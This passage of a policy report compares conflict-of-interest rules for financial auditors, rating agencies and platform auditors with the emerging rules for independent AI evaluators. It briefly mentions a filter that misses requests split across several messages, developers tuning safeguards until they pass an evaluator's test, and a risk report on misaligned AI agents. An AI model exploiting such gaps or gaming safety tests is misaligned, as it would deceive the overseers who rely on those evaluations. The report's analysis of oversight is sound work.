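Accepting a vendor's conflict of interest is risky in the long run because the regulator can become dependent on the vendor. A regulator that hires a vendor because it has no experts of its own can't tell how far to discount the vendor's advice, and each contract makes it easier to put off hiring experts. The maritime authorities could accept the classification societies' dual role partly because inspectors in other countries' ports checked the same ships. Outside the UK institute and its American counterpart, few governments have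 anyone who could independently check an AI model.

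## What have regulators prohibited, and did the bans work?

In July 2002, about eight months after Enron went bankrupt, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars accounting firms from selling many other services to the public companies they audit. European lawmakers later limited how much an auditor can earn from a client and how long it can keep one. Auditors now sell far fewer other services to their audit clients than they did in 2000, but it is much less certain that audits improved as a result.

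### Services an auditor may not sell

Section 201 of the Act bans auditors from providing eight groups of services to their audit clients, and lets the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the audit regulator created by the Act, add others. The SEC applies the ban through its Rule 2-01. Under the version in force in April 2021 (SEC, 2021), an auditor may not keep a client's books, design its financial information systems, value its assets, do its actuarial work or take over its internal audit. The auditor also may not manage the client, recruit its executives, trade investments for it, practise law for it, or give expert opinions to support it in court or before a regulator.

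The bans on bookkeeping, systems design, valuation, actuarial work and internal audit don't apply when the auditor will almost certainly never have to examine the results. They therefore aim to stop auditors from reviewing their own work more than to limit what they earn from clients. For example, an auditor could sell a client $10 million of software for booking meeting rooms, but not a $10,000 program that calculates its revenue. Tax advice isn't on the list of banned services, though the PCAOB later barred auditors from helping clients with some aggressive tax schemes. The client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, must approve permitted services in advance.

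Besides consulting, Rule 2-01 restricts auditors' pay, ownership and business relationships. An auditor may not accept a contingent fee from an audit client for any service, and an audit partner may not earn a bonus for selling that client other services. The bonus rule addresses part of Causholli and colleagues' concern about partners with sales targets. A client may not own a direct stake in its auditor, so Meta's 49% stake in Scale AI would disqualify Scale from auditing Meta. The rule also bars most direct business relationships between auditor and client beyond ordinary sales, which would probably disqualify Accenture from auditing Anthropic.

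The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) has a longer list of banned services for auditors of listed companies, banks and insurers, adding payroll work, most tax services and advice on financing. However, national governments may allow some tax and valuation work that has no material effect on the accounts, so the same service could be legal for an auditor in one country and illegal in another. The European accountants' federation, FEE, warned in *Provision of Non-Audit-Services to Public Interest Entity Statutory Audit Clients* (2014) that the many national options could prevent consistent application.

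IESBA's ethics code relies less on a list of banned services. Since December 2022, it has barred firms from providing listed companies and similar audit clients with any non-assurance service that might create a self-review threat. A list is easier to enforce, but nobody writing one in 2002 could have foreseen firms supplying training data for AI models. IESBA's broader wording would cover that service if the auditor later had to judge what the model learned from the data, although the accounting firm would have to recognise the problem itself.

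### Limits on income

The EU regulation also caps how much an auditor may earn from the services that remain legal. The British version, *Conditions for carrying out statutory audit of public interest entities*, keeps the EU's formula. Once an auditor has sold a client such services for three or more consecutive years:

maximum non-audit fees = 70% × average yearly audit fee over the last three years

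The cap has an odd side effect, because a company that pays more for its audit can also buy more consulting from its auditor.

A separate EU test measures fee dependence. If one client has supplied more than 15% of an auditor's total fees in each of the last three years, the auditor must tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards. If the share stays above 15%, the committee can let the auditor continue for at most two more years. IESBA's code uses the same 15% threshold. After two years above it, the firm must consider having an outside accountant review the audit, and after five it must normally resign.

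Credit rating agencies face a much stricter limit in the United States. Under Rule 17g-5, the SEC (2021) forbids an agency from rating a client that requested the rating and supplied 10% or more of the agency's net revenue in the previous financial year. Revenue from every product and service counts, so an agency can't stay under the limit by labelling part of its fee as consulting. The rule otherwise allows agencies to sell other services to the companies they rate if they disclose and manage the conflict.

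A strict limit can keep small competitors out of the market. An agency whose clients all paid the same amount would need at least eleven of them to comply with the 10% rule. In 2008 the SEC temporarily exempted two small agencies, LACE Financial and Realpoint, from the rule. It later sanctioned LACE for misstating how much of its revenue came from its largest customer, so enforcing even a simple percentage limit depends on accurate accounts. An evaluation vendor that worked only for the developers of the most capable AI models could not meet the same limit, because there are fewer than eleven such developers.

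### Advising and then judging

Before the 2008 financial crisis, critics accused rating agencies of advising banks on how to assemble bundles of mortgages and then rating the results. In 2009 the SEC banned this practice, which it described as an agency "rating its own work". An agency may not rate a security if it or an affiliate has made recommendations about the issuer's structure, assets, debts or activities to the issuer or the bank arranging the deal.

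The SEC still wanted agencies to explain their ratings. An agency may run a pool of mortgages through its model and tell the bank that too many of the houses are in one region for the rating the bank wants, but the agency may not say which loans to replace. The bank has to decide that itself and submit the new pool as if it were a new deal.

Agencies complained that the line was hard to draw, and a 2009 post on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance argued that it remained blurred. A bank can also get most of the benefit of a recommendation by submitting a pool five times and hearing each time what drove the result. Many agencies also let banks run the agencies' models in advance. The SEC knew this and accepted it, because investors want securities with particular ratings and a secret method would have been harder for anyone to check. The rule therefore limits self-review but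 does little to stop clients from designing their products to fit the test.

An AI evaluator under the same rule could report that a filter misses requests split across several messages, but could not recommend a new design. If the developer then adjusted the filter until it passed the evaluator's test, the evaluator would not be judging its own advice, but the test might have become too easy for that filter.

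Some rating agencies asked the SEC to let a separate affiliate give advice from behind an information barrier. The SEC refused because clients would find the advice worth buying only if they then got the ratings they wanted, and the same owners would profit from both businesses. A barrier can stop the two teams from sharing documents, but both teams would still know that their owners benefit when advised clients get those ratings.

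The SEC also barred anyone who determines ratings or develops the methods behind them from negotiating fees. An international code for rating agencies had covered only staff directly involved in ratings. The SEC thought that was too narrow, because a person who sells ratings may not want to make the rating model more conservative.

### Rotation and cooling-off periods

Under American rules, the lead partner on an audit must leave after five years and stay away for five more, while most other senior partners may serve for seven years and return after two. A member of the audit team must generally wait a year before taking a senior financial reporting job at the client. A client's former employee who joins the accounting firm may not help audit any period in which they worked for the client.

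The EU also makes companies change accounting firms after ten years. Governments may extend the limit to twenty years if the company invites competing bids, or to twenty-four if two firms audit it jointly. The old firm then cannot audit the company again for four years. In 2011 the PCAOB considered a similar rule for the United States, but companies and auditors objected strongly. The House of Representatives voted in 2013 to forbid it, and the PCAOB dropped the idea.

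Rotation weakens the financial incentive to please a client, because an auditor has less future profit to lose as its term runs out. In its final year, it has no more audits to keep. But neither the American nor the general EU rules prevent it from becoming the company's consultant as soon as it stops being the auditor, so it might be lenient in its last audit to win that work.

### Separating audit from the rest of the firm

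Britain has tried to change how accounting firms are structured. After the construction company Carillion collapsed in 2018, the competition authority recommended separating the four largest firms' audit practices from their other businesses. In 2020 the Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, set out principles for doing this, and the firms voluntarily agreed to apply them by June 2024. Each audit practice has its own board and accounts, and the profits its partners receive should not persistently exceed what auditing earns.

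This should make audit partners less dependent on their consulting colleagues. But the same partnership still owns both businesses, so the SEC's objection to information barriers applies here too.

EY's leaders tried to go further by splitting the firm in two worldwide. They gave up in April 2023 after American executives resisted, partly over how to divide the tax specialists, who both advise companies and help with audits.

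### Audits of technology platforms

The closest existing rule for technology companies is Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit checks whether they meet their obligations under the Act, such as assessing the risks that their recommendation algorithms create.

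While the law was still a draft, the Counter Extremism Project (2021) called for separating auditing from consulting, because a firm might give a platform a good audit to protect its consulting contracts. The final text (Council of the European Union, 2022) partly does this. An auditor must have proven expertise, must not have sold the platform non-audit services related to the matters it audits in the 12 months before the audit, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterward. It also may not audit the same platform for more than ten consecutive years or charge a fee that depends on the audit's result.

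Because the audits are annual, each cooling-off period leads straight into the next, so a firm cannot sell related services to the platform for as long as it keeps the audit. A firm that loses the audit must wait a year before selling them. This wait closes most of the gap in the rotation rules that lets a departing auditor become a consultant immediately.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) gives "related" a wide meaning. Its examples include software assessments, training, systems maintenance, advice on internal controls, and even occasional tests of content moderation that a platform ordered for its own use. If AI had the same rule, a vendor that tested a developer's safeguards in March for the developer's internal use could not start a formal audit of those safeguards in September.

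But the platform chooses and pays the auditor, and is responsible for checking the auditor's independence. The platform also supplies the benchmarks for measuring its own compliance, and the auditor bases its criteria on them. The auditor may comment on a weak benchmark, but if the platform meets it, the result is still "positive with comments".

#### Who has done the audits

Large accounting firms have done most of the audits under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA). DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) lists the auditors of eight social media platforms in the first round. EY audited Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat, KPMG audited TikTok, Deloitte audited LinkedIn, and FTI Consulting audited X. The article found the reports repetitive and often unambitious.

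EY also audits the accounts of Meta, Alphabet, Pinterest and Snap, and Deloitte audits those of LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft. The Commission's regulation expressly allows one firm to do both audits. This arrangement avoids self-review, since a company's accounts have little to do with its recommendation algorithms, but it doesn't remove the financial incentive. EY's yearly fee for auditing Alphabet's accounts could matter more to it than the fee for auditing YouTube's compliance.

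Nevertheless, *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026), an article in KPMG's magazine Compact, reports that 18 of the 19 audits in 2024, the first under the Act, contained negative conclusions. The exception was Wikipedia's. Its auditor, the AI governance company Holistic AI, advertises in *Independent Audit under the Digital Services Act* that it "Helped Wikimedia Meet DSA Standards". This may just be careless marketing, but an auditor that claims to have helped its client comply doesn't look independent.

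Article 37 did not prevent X from replacing its auditor after a critical audit. FTI Consulting (2024) worked on X's first audit from March to August of that year. According to *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025), FTI's opinions were more critical than those of other auditors, and some were unfavourable to X on obligations that the Commission was already investigating. X then replaced FTI with BDO. The timing doesn't prove why X made the change, but other auditors will have noticed it. Google, by contrast, kept its auditor for the second round (Google, 2025).

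Article 37's ban on related consulting reduced how much business an auditor could lose by criticizing a platform. But unlike random assignment in Gujarat, the rules left the platform free to dismiss its auditor, so FTI could satisfy every independence rule and still lose the client after one critical report.

### One vendor under six rules

Suppose an evaluation vendor earns $20 million a year, including $3 million for auditing one AI developer and $5 million for supplying that developer with testing tools. The developer therefore provides 40% of the vendor's income. The table applies the rules as if they covered AI audits, and assumes these amounts stay the same every year.

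| Rule | Result | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| SEC ban on services | Broken if the audit has to examine what the tools produce | What the tools do and when the vendor supplies them |
| EU 70% cap | Broken from the fourth year, because the limit is $2.1 million | A year without tool sales, which restarts the count |
| EU 15% test | Disclosure after three years, then at most two more years | More income from other clients |
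| IESBA's 15% test | Possible outside review after two years; resignation after five | More income from other clients |
| SEC 10% limit for credit raters | Broken after the first year | Total income above $80 million |
| Article 37 | Broken if the tools relate to what the vendor audits | A gap of 12 months before and after the audit |

Giving up the tools would not make the vendor independent under all of these rules. Its income would fall to $15 million, of which the $3 million audit would be 20%. That share is still above both 15% tests and is twice the limit for credit raters. The vendor would also need other clients, and finding them takes longer than cancelling a contract.

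The result can also depend on dates. Suppose the vendor finishes designing the developer's monitoring system on December 31, 2025, stops supporting it, and agrees in September 2026 to audit the developer's conduct during 2026. The SEC's ban would not apply, because it covers only the period being audited and the time when the auditor is doing the audit. The EU's auditor regulation would bar the vendor, because its ban on designing control systems also covers the year before the audited period. Under Article 37, the vendor could not start the audit in September 2026 but could start in January 2027, even though it would be auditing the same system it had designed.

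A 12-month limit probably works better for company accounts than for AI systems, because last year's bookkeeping soon stops affecting the current accounts, while a developer may use the same monitoring system for years. A rule that applied for as long as the system was in use would address self-review more directly.

The definition of a service matters even more. If the vendor called the $5 million a licence for its audit platform and included it in the audit fee, the 70% cap would no longer cover it, but the credit raters' rule would, because that rule counts all the revenue.

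### Did audits improve after 2002?

The American ban largely stopped auditors from selling the prohibited services to their audit clients. Non-audit services fell from about half of what the average public company paid its auditor to between a fifth and a quarter by 2010, though part of that fall came from rising audit fees and a change in how the SEC classified services.

Companies also manipulated their accounts somewhat less after the Act. In 2008 the accounting researchers Cohen, Dey and Lys found that companies' use of accruals to adjust their profits had grown from 1987 until the Act passed, and then declined. But companies increasingly changed their actual operations instead, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Managers seem to have switched to methods that auditors could not challenge, since an auditor can object to a misleading accrual but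 not to a real discount.

A comparison of the years before and after 2002 can't show how much of the decline in accruals came from the service bans. The Act also made chief executives certify their accounts, required auditors to examine the internal controls of larger companies, and created the PCAOB to inspect audit firms. Auditors and companies had also just seen Arthur Andersen collapse.

Clive Lennox, an accounting researcher, used the PCAOB's later restrictions on tax services as a better test. Some companies had to cut their purchases of tax services from their auditors sharply, while others were hardly affected. Lennox (2016) compared how audit quality changed in the two groups and found no difference, so the restrictions neither measurably improved nor damaged audits. This is some evidence against the fear that auditors would lose valuable knowledge, which was plausible because Kinney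 and colleagues had linked tax work to fewer restatements. We can't infer much from either result about a ban on designing the systems that an auditor later checks.

The evidence that the PCAOB's inspections work is stronger. Some countries kept its inspectors out, which let Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) compare foreign auditors of US-listed companies according to whether the PCAOB could inspect them. Auditors open to inspection issued more warnings that a client might fail and reported more weaknesses in clients' controls, and their clients adjusted their reported profits less. Countries that admit inspectors may differ in other ways from those that don't, but the result agrees with the evidence on repeat measurements in Gujarat.

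### Did rotation help?

Replacing the audit partner seems to help for a while. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014) studied the corrections that auditors in China required before companies published their accounts. Auditors required more corrections in a partner's last year before compulsory rotation and in the new partner's first year. A departing partner knows that a colleague will soon see the files, and the new partner has no past approvals to defend.

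Replacing the whole firm costs more. Italy has required it since 1975, long before the EU did. Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that Italian auditors charged about 7% more than normal in their final year. Their replacements charged 16% less than normal in the first year, although they worked 17% more hours. They later raised their fees by more than enough to make up for the discount, which looks much like the low-balling that DeAngelo described. The quality of reported profits was also lower in a new auditor's first three years than later, as one would expect if auditors need time to learn how a company works.

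The Italian results suggest that a short term would waste much of what an evaluator learns. This would matter a great deal in AI, where evaluators spend months learning a developer's internal systems. The results don't show that compulsory rotation is a mistake, since without it an auditor might stay for forty years and stop asking questions.

The EU's 2014 reform is harder to judge. The rules began to apply in June 2016, but transitional terms let some companies keep their auditors until after 2020. The 70% cap applied only after three years of fees, so for many companies it first took effect in 2020, when the pandemic was disrupting their accounts. Governments also chose different options under the rules. A simple comparison of European audits before and after the reform would therefore not isolate its effects.

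The German payments company Wirecard collapsed in June 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably didn't exist. EY had audited it for about a decade. Germany responded by removing the option to extend the ten-year limit on how long a company can keep the same auditor, and by tightening the rules on other services that auditors sell to the companies they audit. But the most obvious failure was that EY had not properly confirmed the cash with the banks that supposedly held it, and a ban on consulting could not have made it do so.

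### Costs and a shortage of auditors

American companies paid much more for audits after 2002, mostly because of new work on internal controls. The service bans probably added less to their costs. A company had to hire a second firm for banned work, and that firm had to learn things the auditor already knew.

The bans also made it harder for large companies to change auditors. Andersen's collapse had reduced the number of very large accounting firms from five to four, and by 2006 these four audited 98% of US public companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. A bank might use one of them as its auditor, another for internal audit and a third to design its accounting systems. If the fourth audits its main rival and the bank doesn't want to share an auditor, the bank can't switch to another of the four without first ending a consulting contract and perhaps waiting a year.

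This problem would be more serious in AI, where there are few capable evaluators and a ban that disqualified half of them could leave some models with no one qualified to evaluate them.

### Consulting for everyone else

The bans never stopped accounting firms from consulting. When the SEC tightened its rules in 2000, it said the limits did not apply to services for companies a firm didn't audit. EY, KPMG and PwC sold or spun off their main consulting businesses between 2000 and 2002, then built new ones. The four largest firms now get less than half of their revenue from auditing.

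Banning auditors from selling particular services to their audit clients improves individual audits, because the auditor no longer judges its own systems or risks losing a large consulting contract with that client. But a consulting client could become an audit client, and the reverse, so a firm still has reason to stay on good terms with all large companies. Britain's separation of audit from consulting partly addresses this incentive, which a ban on particular services can't do.

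### Breaches of the rules

Firms have continued to break the rules. In 2019 PwC agreed to pay $7.9 million after the SEC found that it had made management decisions about the design of software for an audit client's financial reporting. Auditors had been banned from designing such systems for their clients for 17 years. The SEC also found that PwC had not properly informed audit committees about other work. In total, the findings covered 19 projects for 15 clients.

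In February 2024 the SEC also settled a case against a smaller firm, the former auditor of the electric truck company Lordstown Motors. In *SEC Settlement with Audit Firm Serves as Reminder of Important Independence Rules*, Stanley and Yenter (2024) used the case to warn companies about banned services and the need for advance approval.

These cases can't show how common violations are, since the SEC finds only some of them. TXCPA's *Evaluating the Modernized SEC Rules Governing Auditor Independence* (2022) argued that the SEC had ignored extensive evidence of poor compliance when it revised the rules. That criticism seems fair with regard to enforcement, but better compliance with a ban would improve audits only if the banned conduct was harmful.

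### Recent changes

The revision that TXCPA criticised dates from 2020. The SEC explained in *Qualifications of Accountants* that it wanted to focus on the relationships and services most likely to threaten an auditor's objectivity. It did not change the list of banned services, but it exempted some consumer debts and student loans, narrowed the set of affiliated companies whose ties count against an auditor, and shortened the period over which independence is assessed when an American company first sells shares to the public.

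Much of this was sensible. An accountant's old student loan is unlikely to change an audit, and strict rules about trivial ties distract firms from serious ones. The shorter period for new public companies is more questionable, because a company may have relied heavily on its auditor for other work while it was private.

More recent American proposals concern the inspectors and internal checks that enforce the rules. In 2025 House Republicans voted to abolish the PCAOB and transfer its work to the SEC, saying this would remove duplication, but Senate procedural rules kept the measure out of the final budget law. The PCAOB also postponed its 2024 quality control standards by a year, until December 2026, because some firms were struggling to prepare. According to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*, the PCAOB has since proposed rescinding parts of the standards,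 including a requirement that the largest auditors employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control systems.

These proposals would keep the penalties for auditors caught breaking the independence rules but weaken the checks that could catch them. The evidence for inspection and outside checking is stronger than the evidence for most of the bans, so keeping the bans while weakening the checks could prioritize the wrong safeguards.

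Europe has moved more slowly. The EU's auditor regulation remains in force, and its next review is due by June 2028, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2014/537* (2014). After Carillion's collapse, successive British governments promised to replace the Financial Reporting Council with a regulator with stronger legal powers. Parliament had not passed the necessary law by the end of 2025, and the separation of the largest firms still depended on the firms' consent.

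## What independence do AI laws and evaluators' own standards require?

The strictest independence rules in AI law apply to particular uses, such as face recognition and hiring. Evaluators of the most capable general-purpose models mostly follow voluntary standards, which some of them helped to write. Those standards rely largely on disclosure, whereas financial auditors have had to stop selling some services to their audit clients.

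### Notified bodies in the EU

Under the EU's AI Act, some high-risk AI systems need approval from a notified body before they go on sale. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a national authority has cleared to check products. Article 31 of the Act, which has applied since August 2, 2025, requires the body to be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of anyone else with an economic interest in that system, and of the company's competitors. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems. They also may not do anything that might compromise their judgement as assessors, in particular consultancy.

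As written, this is stricter than the American rules for auditors. An accounting firm may design the accounting system of a company it doesn't audit, but a notified body may not help design a high-risk AI system for anyone. However, Article 31 does not cap how much a notified body may earn from one client or set a cooling-off period.

The company usually chooses and pays the notified body, as in financial audit, but the Act makes it harder to shop for a lenient one. The company must declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, and a body that refuses an approval must inform the others. Bond issuers, by contrast, can collect several ratings and use the best one.

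Few AI systems need this approval. It applies mainly to AI in products that already needed outside checks, such as medical devices, and to some biometric systems. Companies that make hiring software check their own compliance. The obligations for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them. The scheme doesn't cover general-purpose models, so Article 31 doesn't restrict what METR or Apollo Research may sell to OpenAI.

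### The EU's Code of Practice

A different part of the Act covers general-purpose models. Developers can show they comply with it by following a voluntary Code of Practice or in some other way. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on August 2, 2025, and the Commission could start enforcing them on August 2, 2026. Models released before the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, and Meta refused.

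A developer that has signed the Code must normally have both its own staff and independent outsiders evaluate any model that poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale. Under the Code, evaluators are independent if they do not depend on the developer financially, operationally or for management, and reach their conclusions free from its control.

The Code sets no percentage for financial dependence and doesn't list forbidden services. The vendor in the previous section's example, which got 40% of its income from one developer, would surely count as dependent. A vendor that got 12% might not, even if it had written the developer's training tasks. The definition therefore misses self-review, because a vendor can judge its own work without depending on the client financially.

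The Code gives outside evaluators more protection once a model is on the market. According to the Future of Life Institute, developers must give enough independent evaluators free access to their most advanced models, including versions with minimal safeguards, and must publish the criteria for choosing them. Developers may not train on the evaluators' inputs and outputs without consent, which partly addresses the problem of tests becoming training data. They also may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who test in good faith and follow rules such as those on sensitive data. Developers can normally delay publication of evaluators' findings by no more than 30 business days.

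A developer can go without an outside evaluation before release if it searched early and found nobody qualified, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty. This exception is reasonable while there are so few evaluators. However, a stricter definition of independence could lead to fewer outside evaluations, since a developer that rejected every candidate as having a conflict of interest could cite the shortage. The European Commission's AI Office has held a workshop on the problem and published a report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

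### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 has the most detailed definition of an independent AI auditor of any American law that has been in force for several years. The city has enforced it since July 5, 2023. The law bans the use of automated tools to screen job applicants unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results.

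The city's rules disqualify an auditor who:

- is or was involved in using, developing or distributing the tool,
- works for the employer or the tool's vendor at any point during the audit, or
- has a direct financial interest, or a material indirect one, in either company during the audit.

The first condition has no time limit, so someone who helped build the tool in 2019 can never audit it. This guards against self-review better than a 12-month limit would. The rules are looser about money. They don't cap fees, and they let the auditor sell the vendor unrelated services unless the contract amounts to a financial interest in the vendor.

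The audit itself is narrow. For a tool that selects or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex and each racial or ethnic group:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the auditor doesn't have to decide whether the tool is fair. This gives a lenient auditor less room to help a client than in an AI safety evaluation, where the verdict depends on judgement. The auditor could still accept unrepresentative data, though.

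Enforcement has been weak. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Most of the others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the city's enforcement agency had received two complaints in two years. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors looked at the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

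A good definition of independence achieves little if most employers never publish an audit. As in Gujarat, the comptroller's repeat check found much more than the first one did, although the agency had no client to please.

### Other American rules

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is mainly a disclosure law. Large developers of the most capable models must publish a safety framework, including how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must report how far third-party evaluators were involved. The law doesn't require them to hire an evaluator, and it doesn't define independence. A developer could comply by naming a vendor as its evaluator without disclosing that the vendor had also supplied its training data. New York State's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, also centres on published safety plans and incident reports.

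In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but the governor vetoed it. Under SB 813, introduced in 2025, the state's attorney general would approve private organisations to certify AI models, and a certificate would help a developer defend itself in some lawsuits. When deciding whether to approve an organisation, the attorney general would consider, among other things, how independent it was of the AI industry. These organisations might lose developers' business by refusing certificates, so their independence would depend heavily on how often the attorney general checked their work.

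*Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the nonprofit Center for Democracy and Technology, surveyed the proposals for outside assessment that state and federal lawmakers, the executive branch and the industry had made by September 2026. The Center cautioned that it is still very hard to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. This complicates any independence rule, because a regulator can't easily tell a lenient evaluator from one that used a poor test. In October, LAist's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reported that California wanted mandatory AI audits, but that lawmakers were still learning about the pitfalls.

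The White House has relied on promises from AI companies, which pledged in the Accord on Super Intelligence, as Anthropic describes it, to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), an opinion piece in Fortune, complained of a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who audits the AI auditors. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments and certified Anthropic's AI management system in 2025. The firm would profit if governments required accreditation, and Fortune disclosed that it sells the services discussed in the piece. The question is still a good one, and the certification industry has had an answer to it for decades.

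### ISO/IEC 42006

Companies can get a certificate showing that their system for managing AI meets ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in 2023. ISO/IEC 42006, from July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that issue these certificates. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for organisations that certify management systems.

ISO/IEC 17021-1 bans consultancy more strictly than most rules for financial auditors do. Neither a certification body nor any other part of the same legal entity may sell management system consultancy to anyone. Consultancy includes writing a client's procedures or giving it specific solutions, but general training is allowed. If the body has done a company's internal audits, it should wait at least two years before certifying that company. The same period applies to an individual assessor who has advised the client.

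The standard sets no percentage limit on income from one client, but a certification body must examine its sources of income and show that commercial pressure doesn't compromise its impartiality. Accreditation bodies check the work of certification bodies, partly by watching their staff audit clients. Accreditation is the industry's answer to Desai's question, though certification bodies pay the accreditation bodies that check them.

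These rules would do little about an evaluation vendor that also sells training data. The ban covers advice on management systems, and supplying 5,000 training tasks doesn't clearly count as such advice. The certificate covers how a company organises its work on AI, such as who is responsible for which risks, so a developer could have excellent procedures and still release a model with a weak safeguard.

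### AEF-1

The AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1 on December 4, 2025. It is the closest thing that evaluators of the most capable models have to a common code of conduct. It covers an evaluator's independence, access and transparency, and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. The forum has twelve member organisations, according to *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). Transluce founded and chairs the forum, according to Transluce's *Governance* page, and METR staff contributed to the standard, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025).

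Section 2.2 reads: "The system provider did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator." The system provider is usually the AI developer under evaluation, so an evaluator owned by the developer would fail this condition.

Section 2.2 presumably allows a developer to pay for an evaluation, because an ordinary fee does not amount to financial control. Transluce designed its policy to be consistent with AEF-1. The policy lets it accept developers' money for evaluations or products as long as it discloses this. As of November 2026, Transluce had done no paid evaluations.

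Under section 2.4(3), an evaluator must disclose if a competitor of the developer holds an equity stake in the evaluator. The provisions on shares also cover an individual evaluator's spouse, partner and dependants.

**Employment.** The question in section 2.4(5) is whether any staff on the evaluation "simultaneously work" for the developer or its direct competitors.

Section 2.4 requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation. Section 2.3 requires it to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy.

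Most of these provisions require an evaluator to disclose a conflict and leave readers to judge it. For example, a vendor that sold training data to a developer might meet AEF-1 by disclosing the sale in its report. The disclosure would help readers, but they could not estimate how much the sale had influenced the findings. Moore and colleagues' experiments on auditors and advisers suggest that the evaluators themselves might not know how much it had influenced them.

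The forum's open letter of September 2026 lists three early adopters: Transluce, in an evaluation of how models respond to users' mental health problems; METR, in a risk report; and SecureBio, in its principles. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the danger of misaligned AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. It opens by stating that, except where noted, no further redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. METR also filled in the checklist for its November assessment of Anthropic.

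Two of these three adopters helped to create the standard, so AEF-1 has mostly bound organisations that already found its terms acceptable. It isn't unusual for a young profession to write its own standards, and American accountants did so for audits of public companies until the PCAOB took over in 2003. If an evaluator fills in the AEF-1 checklist carelessly, only readers who notice can hold it to account.

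### The open letter

The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) goes further than AEF-1. When the forum published it on September 18, more than 100 people had signed it, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and several heads of evaluation organisations. They signed as individuals, so the letter doesn't commit their employers.

The letter's first condition has the strongest protection against conflicts of interest. It would stop AI companies from owning or governing an organisation that embeds evaluators, rule out "other significant commercial business" between them, and forbid any payment that depends on the findings. An evaluator that also sold a developer $5 million of testing tools would have to disclose the sale under AEF-1, but under the letter it could not be an embedded evaluator unless the sale was considered too small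 to be "significant".

The letter does not define "significant". A threshold would have helped, because embedded evaluators and developers both have reasons to interpret the word leniently. The letter also refers to companies in the plural. Read literally, the condition covers business with any leading developer, so a vendor that supplied training data to Anthropic could not embed staff at OpenAI. It isn't clear whether the signatories intended this.

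The condition would probably rule out Accenture evaluating Anthropic, because the two companies have a separate business partnership. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic would pay Accenture to embed evaluators, and that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better. The fee alone would be acceptable under the letter.

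The other four conditions deal with what happens once the evaluators are inside. Developers should:

- embed several organisations with different expertise, and let them explain where they disagree,
- allow evaluators to talk to the board directly and to publish their evidence, subject to a redaction process that is limited in time and purpose,
- not retaliate over unflattering findings, and
- give evaluators the access that senior employees doing similar work have.

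The condition on retaliation includes funding that evaluators can count on even after an unflattering report. Such funding would lower R, the future profit that an evaluator risks by being honest, in the condition for honest reporting from the section on client payment. AEF-1 can't guarantee this funding because it mostly lists things for the evaluator to do, and the money comes from someone else.

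The letter is not binding either. Its signatories call for standardising, codifying and enforcing such conditions, and cite AEF-1 as an example of how to begin.

### Past employers and future ones

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, December 3, 2026) argues that the AEF-1 standard is full of loopholes that ordinary conflict-of-interest policies closed long ago. Some people involved in the project had pointed Joe Bak-Coleman to the standard after his first post about the forum criticised its members' ties to the AI industry.

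He notes that AEF-1 runs to about 19 pages, while the conflict-of-interest policy of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors takes roughly one, and that nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references are about AI. The comparison of length is a little unfair, because AEF-1 also covers access and transparency. His criticism of the references is stronger, because medicine and accountancy have studied these conflicts for decades. If AEF-1 had drawn on that work, it would probably have covered the recent past.

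The employment question covers only people who work for the developer at the time of the evaluation. An evaluator who left the company a month earlier, just finished a consulting contract with it, or is considering a job offer from it could still answer no. By contrast, the journal PNAS treats interests from the previous 48 months as relevant.

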